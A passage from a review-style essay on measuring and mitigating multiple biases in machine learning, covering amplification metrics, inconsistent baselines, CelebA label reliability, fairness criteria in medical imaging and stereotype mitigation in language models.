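| land, daylight | 98.8% | 10 / 8 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| land, dusk | 50% | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| water, daylight | 50% | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| water, dusk | 1.2% | 2 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 |

(Out of ten true landbirds / out of ten true waterbirds.)

Model A uses both biases, model B mostly uses the bird, and model C guesses.

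Model A gets 100% of the aligned-aligned images right, 80% in each of the two mixed groups and 20% of the double-conflicting images. Its unbiased accuracy, the average of the four, is 70%, and its worst-group accuracy is 20%.

Multi-attribute bias amplification (MABA) compares a model's predictions with the training data. Dwivedi and colleagues describe it as follows, where M is the number of combinations of bias values:

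MABA = (1/M) × sum of |predicted share in test − share in training|

A share is the percentage of images with a given combination that have a given label. The sum includes only combination-label pairs whose share in training is above chance. For model A, these are landbirds over land in daylight and waterbirds over water at dusk. For each combination, the model predicts the usual bird in 90% of cases, compared with a share of 98.8% in training, so MABA is (8.8 + 8.8) / 4 = 4.4.

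Dwivedi and colleagues propose scaled bias amplification (SBA), which uses only the test data:

SBA = (1/(G × M)) × sum of |predicted share − true share| / √n

Here G is the number of labels and n is the number of test images with that combination. The formula adds a tiny constant to n to avoid dividing by zero. For model A, four of the eight shares are wrong by 40 points and n is 20, so SBA is 160 / (8 × 4.47) = 4.5.

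| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbiased accuracy | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| worst-group accuracy | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| MABA (lower is better) | 4.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| SBA (lower is better) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

MABA is lowest for the most biased model. The test set is balanced and the training set isn't, so when a model stops using the biases, its predictions move away from the training shares. The formula counts any such move as amplification, regardless of direction.

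SBA avoids this problem, but it gives model B the same score as random guessing. It compares how often a model predicts each label, not whether the predictions are right, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

SBA scores also cannot be compared across test sets of different sizes, because SBA divides by √n. If the test set were four times as large and the model made the same proportion of errors, SBA would be half as high. Dividing by √n also gives rare combinations more weight, although their shares are the noisiest. Dwivedi and colleagues intend this weighting as a compromise between noise and sensitivity to rare groups.

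Worst-group accuracy is less reliable when there are many biases, because a group can score low by chance. With six biases, each image is either aligned or conflicting on each one, which makes 64 groups. If a model is right 80% of the time in every group and each group has 20 test images, there is a nearly 90% chance that at least one group will score 60% or less.

### Where published scores disagree

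Dwivedi and colleagues report results on the same conflicts for plain training, BAdd and GMBM. They measure accuracy on people who contradict the make-up bias in CelebA and on images that contradict the sports bias in COCO.

| Dataset | Score | Plain training | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-CMNIST, 99% match | unbiased accuracy | 25.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| | MABA | 14.5 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| | SBA | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
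| CelebA | accuracy | 84.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| | MABA | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| | SBA | 0.37 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| COCO | accuracy | 64.6% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| | MABA | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| | MABA without rare pairs | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| | SBA | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

On FB-CMNIST, MABA ranks the three models in the reverse of the correct order, as in the bird example. Dwivedi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test distributions, and they are right that this difference makes MABA unsuitable here. Leaving out rare pairs or weighting pairs by frequency didn't change the order. But at a 95% match, MABA was slightly lower for the debiased models than for plain training, so its ranking isn't consistent across versions of the same dataset.

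On COCO, leaving out pairs that were rare in training changed BAdd's result from slightly worse than plain training to much better. A paper whose conclusion depends on such a cutoff should report results for several cutoffs.

On CelebA, BAdd is more accurate than plain training for both lipstick and make-up, yet its SBA is almost four times as high. This could happen if plain training's errors cancel out. Suppose a group has ten men and ten women. A model that mistakes two men for women and two women for men is 80% accurate but predicts the right share of each, while a model that mistakes only two men is 90% accurate but its shares are off by ten points. SBA also gives extra weight to rare combinations, such as make-up without lipstick, so a few errors there could raise it too. The averages can't settle the question, but a table of predictions for each combination would.

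Accuracy in every group should therefore be the main result, and SBA can supplement it for people who care about how often a model predicts each label. MABA makes sense only when the training and test data have the same skew, and even then a signed version would be more useful.

### One dataset, different baselines

Scores from different papers can disagree even when they share a dataset and a formula. The table shows unbiased accuracy on Multi-Color MNIST.

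| Method | Reported by | Plain training | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebiAN | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 72.0% | 14.6 |
| BISE with finetuning | De Moura Matos and colleagues | 58.2% | 70.6% | 12.4 |
| reweighting | Kim and colleagues (2024) | 74.2% | 77.6% | 3.4 |
| gradient-based group weights | Kim and colleagues (2024) | 74.2% | 80.0% | 5.8 |

Plain training in the last two rows is better than the finetuned BISE subnetwork and DebiAN. The plain training results from De Moura Matos and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues differ by 16 points, more than any gain in the table. Random seeds can't explain this, because the standard deviations were 0.6 and 1.1 points. Most of the difference comes from images where only the left colour is wrong, on which accuracy was 30.3% in one paper and 79.5% in the other.

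Both papers used small fully connected networks, so the cause is more likely the training settings. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 images. Kim and colleagues used batches of 512 and, for their own method, a learning rate of 0.02. They also chose their settings on this dataset by test-set accuracy, which they say follows earlier work. This tends to make scores too high, but it isn't clear whether they tuned plain training the same way.

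Kim and colleagues ran plain training and reweighting themselves but copied the scores for LfF, EIIL, PGI and DebiAN from Li and colleagues. In their table, DebiAN is therefore 2 points worse than plain training, whereas in the original paper it was almost 15 points better. The comparison mixes two experimental setups, so it doesn't show that DebiAN performs worse than plain training.

BISE improved the weaker network it started from, so the comparison does not show that BISE is worse than no treatment. It does weaken the claim that methods such as BISE represent progress, because better settings for plain training might have achieved as much.

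"Unbiased accuracy" has two meanings. For Multi-Color MNIST, it is the average accuracy over four equally weighted groups. For FB-CMNIST and the dataset with six biases, it is the accuracy on a test set where each bias matches the label at the chance rate. If Multi-Color MNIST used such a test set, neither colour would match the label in most images, so the plainly trained network's score would fall from 58.2% to 16.7%, and the finetuned BISE subnetwork's from 70.6% to 27.3%.

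### A minimum reporting checklist

A report on a model treated for several biases should include at least the following:

1. What each bias is, how often it matches each label, and whether the biases are independent given the label.
2. The number of training, validation and test images in every group, including empty groups.
3. Accuracy in every group before and after treatment, with the spread over at least three runs. If there are too many groups, give accuracy by the number of biases contradicted, and separately for images that contradict only one bias.
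4. Accuracy on data with the same skew as the training set.
5. The exact formula for every summary score. Amplification scores also need the size of the test set and a table of predictions for each combination of biases.
6. Results for plain training and simple reweighting with the same network and tuning effort, with any scores copied from other papers clearly marked.
7. Which bias labels the method used, including those used to choose settings or decide when to stop. The test set should play no part in these choices.
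8. Results for at least one bias that the method did not treat, and for one dataset that nobody skewed on purpose.

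## What the results say about fairness to people

A classifier can do well on every group in a debiasing benchmark and still treat people unfairly. Most of the scores so far compare images that match a bias with images that contradict it, and neither set of images corresponds to a group of people. Suppose a model for the cheekbone task in MultiCelebA has these accuracies:

| | High cheekbones | No high cheekbones |
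|---|---|---|
| women | 95% | 95% |
| men | 75% | 75% |

Women with high cheekbones and men without them are aligned with the gender bias, and the other two combinations conflict with it. If all four are equally common, the model makes five times as many mistakes on men as on women, yet it seems free of the bias because its accuracy is 85% on both the aligned and the conflicting images.

### From conflicting images to fair use

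Five more things are needed before good accuracy on conflicting images supports a claim that a model is fair in use:

1. **The right attributes.** Someone has to work out which groups the model could harm, including groups for which the data have no labels.
2. **Reliable labels.** Both the attribute and the outcome have to record what their names suggest.
3. **A fairness criterion.** Equal accuracy, equal selection rates and equal error rates are different goals, and a model often can't meet all of them.
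4. **Data from the deployment population.** Error rates measured at one hospital may not hold at another.
5. **Evidence about consequences.** Someone has to check where the model is used and what happens to people after its decision.

A fairness audit by age, sex and race alone could overlook a group of patients for whom a model works poorly. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and all of them did worse on pneumothorax patients who had no drain. Those patients are more likely to be still waiting for treatment, so a missed diagnosis would harm them most.

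### What CelebA's labels record

Many of the results on photographs depend on CelebA's labels, some of which are hard to reproduce. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images.

| Attribute | Images on which the two disagreed | Role in the tests described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| male | 23 | bias or task |
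| blond hair | 101 | task |
| lipstick | 133 | bias |
| young | 169 | bias |
| heavy make-up | 181 | bias |
| high cheekbones | 512 | task |

On high cheekbones, the task in MultiCelebA, the two people agreed no more often than expected by chance. CelebA's own cheekbone labels are not random, however, since they differed in only 343 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. The original labellers must have followed some rule, but other people can't work it out from the attribute's name. The rule may have involved smiling, which *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) found to be linked to high cheekbones in the labels.

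Some labels are also wrong. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images whose label implied a beard and found no beard in 39% of them, often because short facial hair is ambiguous. Le and colleagues tested PRUSC on 64 people labeled as blond and bearded. If the error rate is the same in that group, about 25 of them have no beard.

Gender is among CelebA's most consistent labels, but that doesn't show that it records what people usually mean by gender. Park and He point out that the "male" label is someone's classification of a person's appearance, not the person's sex or gender identity. CelebA's creators said only that a professional labelling company produced the annotations.

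This makes it hard to call make-up a spurious cue for gender. Across the whole dataset, the "male" label has a correlation of −0.67 with heavy make-up and −0.79 with lipstick. If the labellers judged gender by appearance, they probably used make-up as evidence, so it is part of what the label means. If the task is instead to recognise people's own gender, make-up is an unreliable cue, but the label is also the wrong target. BAdd and GMBM scored above 90% on people who contradict the make-up bias, which shows that their predictions usually match the labels for men in make-up and women without it, but not that they get those people's own gender right.

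An accurate model can also reproduce a prejudice in its labels. Park and He studied the label "attractive". Women received it more often than men, but a set of traits linked to ageing and masculinity lowered women's odds of getting it much more than men's. A classifier that matched every label would make no errors in any group, but it would reproduce this double standard.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

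Two common criteria compare a model's decisions across groups. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, means that the model gives a positive result to the same share of each group. Equalized odds, or equal error rates, means that the groups have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the condition whom the model flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the condition whom the model misses).

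Equal accuracy guarantees neither. Suppose a screening model examines 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 200 in each group are ill:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| ill and flagged | 120 | 180 |
| ill and missed | 80 | 20 |
| healthy and flagged | 20 | 80 |
| healthy and cleared | 780 | 720 |
| accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| selection rate | 14% | 26% |
| false positive rate | 2.5% | 10% |
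| false negative rate | 40% | 10% |

Healthy people in group B are four times as likely as those in group A to get a false alarm, while ill people in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be missed. Worst-group accuracy would reveal both problems if the groups were also split by label, as in the usual tests on blond hair in CelebA. If the groups were split by attribute alone, accuracy would be 90% in each.

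Something similar happens with real X-rays. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 classifiers for findings such as pneumothorax at two hospitals. They used AUROC to measure how well each model ranked patients. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it. They also measured false positives at one decision threshold for all groups, and corrected their tests for the large number of models.

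No model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But the difference in false positive rates was significant in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 images without the finding. At the second, it was 6.

This happens when a model's scores run higher for one group, whether or not its members have the finding. A shared threshold then flags more healthy people in that group, but it also tends to catch more ill people, so it is unclear which group is worse off. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining the model. They did not test adjusting thresholds by group, which would require knowing each patient's group. Their results also do not show that ranking is equally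 good for every race, because the tests would typically have missed AUROC differences below about 0.07 or 0.08.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict when a condition is more common in one group. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another have the condition. The first two rows below describe a model with equal error rates. The last two describe a model that ranks every patient perfectly but has to flag 30% of each group.

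| Criterion | Share who are ill | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal error rates | 20% | 26% | 10% | 10% | 69% |
| equal error rates | 40% | 42% | 10% | 10% | 86% |
| equal selection rates | 20% | 30% | 12.5% | 0% | 67% |
| equal selection rates | 40% | 30% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

In the example, forcing equal selection rates makes even a perfect ranking miss a quarter of the ill people in the group with more illness. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that, in general, equal selection rates force the two groups' shares of wrong decisions to add up to at least the difference in their rates of illness. This is because a group's share of wrong decisions can't be smaller than the gap between its selection rate and its true rate of illness.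 Both groups in the example have 10% wrong decisions, which add up to exactly the 20-point difference.

Equal error rates also have a drawback. A flagged patient is ill 69% of the time in one group and 86% in the other, so the same result is stronger evidence of illness in the second group.

The choice of fairness criterion depends on how the decision affects people. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assessed fairness by the error that would delay treatment. This is a false negative for a model that detects disease, but a false positive for a model that predicts "no finding", where a false positive means telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong.

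A small gap isn't enough either, as FFW's equal but low accuracy on Multi-Color MNIST showed. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write X-ray reports, an adversarial fairness method's reports scored 9.4 on a measure of clinical quality, compared with 34.3 for the paper's own method.

### Removing information about a person's group

BISE, FFW and GMBM all penalise a network for keeping or using information about a bias. This makes sense for a digit's colour, which is irrelevant to its shape. But sex or age can be related to disease, so removing all trace of them may also remove medical information.

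Parikh and colleagues tested this on five datasets of tabular records and two chest X-ray tasks. To make the groups differ more, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with fewer of them. They trained some models so that their internal features had the same distribution in every group, which leads to equal selection rates. In others, the features matched only among people with the same label, which leads to equal error rates. The table shows one tabular dataset, Dutch, and the task of detecting fluid in the lungs (edema).

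| Data | Features matched | AUROC | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | no | 0.90 | 30 points | 5 points |
| Dutch | across everyone | 0.71 | 1 point | 31 points |
| Dutch | within each label | 0.89 | 27 points | 3 points |
| edema | no | 0.84 | 15 points | 10 points |
| edema | across everyone | 0.83 | 1 point | 5 points |
| edema | within each label | 0.83 | 5 points | 2 points |

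Matching features across everyone widened the gap in error rates on four of the five tabular datasets, creating a new bias there. But on both X-ray tasks, it halved or nearly halved the gap. Parikh and colleagues think such benefits arise because the removal is incomplete. A separate classifier could still predict sex from the treated edema features with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. In their view, plain training stores more demographic information than the task needs, and removing the excess helps. Matching within each label did better on almost every dataset, and it is safer when the condition is more common in some groups than in others.

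Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also found a benefit from partial removal. They erased from the features of chest X-ray models the information that a linear classifier could use to predict sex, race and age. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the models called ill patients healthy. They fitted the erasure on all patients, including the test patients, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the information but not how well the method would work on new patients.

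### Several protected attributes at once

Treating one protected attribute, such as sex or race, can make a model less fair with respect to another. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit and health care. They applied each method to one attribute, then measured how fairness changed for an attribute the method had ignored. They repeated this with four types of model and three fairness measures, 20 times each.

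Fairness for the ignored attribute got worse in 57.5% of cases on average, but random variation alone would make it worse about half the time. The 29.1% of cases with a large and statistically significant deterioration are better evidence of a real effect. If there were no such effect, only about 1% of cases should meet that standard with 20 independent runs on each side of the comparison.

The average also hides big differences between methods:

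| Method | Ignored attribute got worse | Large, significant deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| equalized odds processing (adjusts a finished model's predictions) | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| reject option classification (reverses uncertain decisions) | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE (generates extra examples) | 88.3% | 63.3% |

Reweighting for one attribute therefore had almost no large side effects on the other, while reject option classification often did. To reduce sex bias, reject option classification gives favourable outcomes to women and unfavourable ones to men in uncertain cases. Chen and colleagues explain that the uncertain cases tend to include white women and non-white men, so the method can widen the gap between races.

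They also suggest that side effects are rarer when the two attributes are positively correlated, because treating one then partly treats the other. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only five datasets, all with correlations close to zero. Two of these datasets had nearly identical correlations, yet the ignored attribute got worse in 74% of cases for one pair of tasks and in 49% for the matching pair.

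Decisions can look fair for each attribute separately but unfair for combinations of attributes. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 40% of white women and 60% of non-white women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but non-white men and white women are 20 percentage points behind the other two groups. Intersectional fairness compares groups defined by a combination of attributes, and Chen and colleagues measure it as the largest difference between any two of these groups.

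When the methods were given both attributes, reweighting improved intersectional fairness in 90% of cases. The best method, MAAT, which combines models trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute, improved it in 98%. Reject option classification improved it in only 7%. Averaged over all methods, accuracy fell by 2.4%, compared with 2.1% when treating one attribute. The loss in F1-score, which is more sensitive to errors on the rarer label, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%.

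As with UrbanCars, treating both attributes together works better than treating only one, and simple reweighting is hard to improve on. But each dataset had only two protected attributes, and adding more would leave some combinations with too few people for reweighting or testing.

### Stereotypes in language models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) is the most direct test of this problem in language models. The researchers applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each technique targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers then tested the models on all four topics.

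Two of the techniques subtract a "bias direction" from a model's internal activations, in one layer or in five. A third adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights. It is unrelated to the image-editing method of the same name.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The language score L is the percentage of examples in which the model finds at least one of the two related continuations more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The combined score is

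L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A lower combined score does not necessarily mean more bias. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 gets 72. If L falls to 80 and S stays the same, the score falls to 64, although the model is no more biased towards stereotypes.

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted topic in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. On the other topics, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 measurements. Chand and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias often makes others worse.

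Chand and colleagues' averages suggest that part of this was general damage rather than one bias replacing another, because the treatments also harmed their own targets. Techniques aimed at stereotypes about professions lowered the combined score for professions by 3.2 points. Those aimed at race lowered it by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for professions. The language score fell in seven of the ten models. The stereotype score alone is better evidence of a real side effect, since in many experiments it fell for the targeted bias and rose for others.

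They used a 5% significance level and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. This matters less for the overall count than for individual results. If the techniques had no effect, about 12 of the 480 measurements (2.5%) would look significantly worse by chance, compared with the roughly 150 they found. But the two average drops of 3.2 points have p-values of about 0.03. With 16 combinations of targeted and tested topics, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.003, so neither drop would count as significant.

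The results for religion are the least reliable because StereoSet has only 78 examples on that topic, so one changed answer can move the combined score by up to 2.6 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticisms that some of StereoSet's examples are badly written or don't describe harmful stereotypes. The study is good evidence that these techniques are imprecise, but it doesn't show that reducing one stereotype must strengthen another.

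### Whether the gains survive a move to new hospitals

Medical images provide the best evidence about deployment, because researchers can test a model on patients from a hospital it has never seen. In an early study, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven artefacts in skin images, including rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners. They built "trap sets" in which the artefacts predicted cancer in training and its absence in testing.

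One method tested replaces everything outside the lesion with an average background. Another, LNTL, from *Learning Not to Learn*, trains a network to make all seven artefacts hard to predict from its features. The table shows the same small network's AUROC, where 50% is chance. The last two columns use images from a separate collection.

| Treatment | Trap test | Outside images, skin microscope | Outside images, ordinary camera |
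|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| average background | 62.4% | 70.5% | – |
| LNTL | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

The average background did best on the trap test, where the biases are contradicted, and worst on the outside microscope images, although its shortfall there is within the variation between runs. The trap test therefore didn't identify the best model for new data. None of the artefacts is a trait of people, so these results are evidence about reliability, not fairness between groups.

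To test fairness directly, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from a Boston hospital, using several debiasing methods, and measured gaps between groups defined by age, race, sex, and sex and race together. Debiasing worked well at the original hospital. For example, the rate at which models trained without debiasing missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and an adversarial method called DANN could close this gap with little loss of AUROC.

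They then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. For each of 16 combinations of condition and attribute, they checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest on the new data. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the new data, and in three the relationship was only weakly positive. In the other eight, fairness carried over moderately well. So a model's fairness at one hospital is some evidence that it will be fair at another, but not enough to rely on.

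In one example, a "no finding" model trained on data from Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues found that, across 42 external tests, models whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics had smaller error gaps between groups, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. This can be reconciled with Parikh and colleagues' result if plain training stores too much demographic information. Reducing the excess would then help, while removing all demographic information could do harm when a condition is more common in one group. In Yang and colleagues' study, models with smaller error gaps also tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning that the same predicted risk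 was less accurate for some groups than for others.

Knowing what causes a performance gap may help a fix work on new data. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) examined models that outline the heart in MRI scans and performed differently across ethnic groups. Showing the model more examples from the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap on the original data but not on external data, where the untreated model had no significant gap. Earlier work had traced the difference mainly to parts of the image outside the heart, and cropping these away improved performance for both groups on the external data.

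Few developers collect this kind of evidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Only 27 tested a model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared accuracy across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points. None had tested a remedy on patients who arrived after the researchers had finalised the method.

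A drop in overall accuracy can also affect patients. According to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, some models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside sites, while most still detected over 85% of cases. Lower specificity means more false alarms, and if one group's scores are already higher, that group will get more of them.

Even good error rates at the new hospital wouldn't show whether patients are better off. Yang and colleagues warn that a fair model may not lead to equitable outcomes. Two groups with the same false negative rate can suffer very different harm if one waits months longer for a follow-up scan. Nearly all the studies here measure only the model's predictions, so they can't show whether patients benefit.

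### What controlled experiments add

The weakness of field data is that several things change at once. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between hospitals in how common each condition was, in the images themselves, and in how both varied between groups. When a fairness gap appears after a model moves to a new hospital, it is hard to tell which of these differences caused it.

Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which a condition was equally common in two groups, then tested them on data from which they had removed positive examples of one group. Nothing else about the people with each label changed. For the model with features matched across everyone, the gap in selection rates grew from 2 points to 19. For the model with features matched within each label, the gap in error rates stayed small, moving from 5 points to 3. A change in how common a condition is can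 therefore break a guarantee about selection rates while leaving one about error rates intact. A comparison of two hospitals could not have shown this, because hospitals can differ in other ways too.

Planted biases have the same advantage. In Multi-Color MNIST, the researchers know both colour biases, every bias label is correct, and the digit labels are undisputed. Noisy annotations or a forgotten third attribute therefore can't explain why BISE misreads most digits when neither colour is the one usually paired with that digit. This is a specific reason to doubt such a method for race and sex, where labels are less reliable, and to ask for evidence that it works on people in the rare combinations.

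That doubt can be misplaced, as LfF's better results on MultiCelebA showed. Failure on planted biases is therefore a reason to test a method further, not to reject it for every use. Success is weaker evidence about fairness to people, because the digit datasets don't include the disputed labels, the choice between fairness criteria or the change of hospital.

Before using a model, a hospital can run a controlled test by resampling data from its own patients so that a condition becomes rarer in one group. It can then check whether the error rates stay stable and whether the shared threshold is still appropriate. The test requires reliable diagnoses and enough patients in each group, but no new scans.
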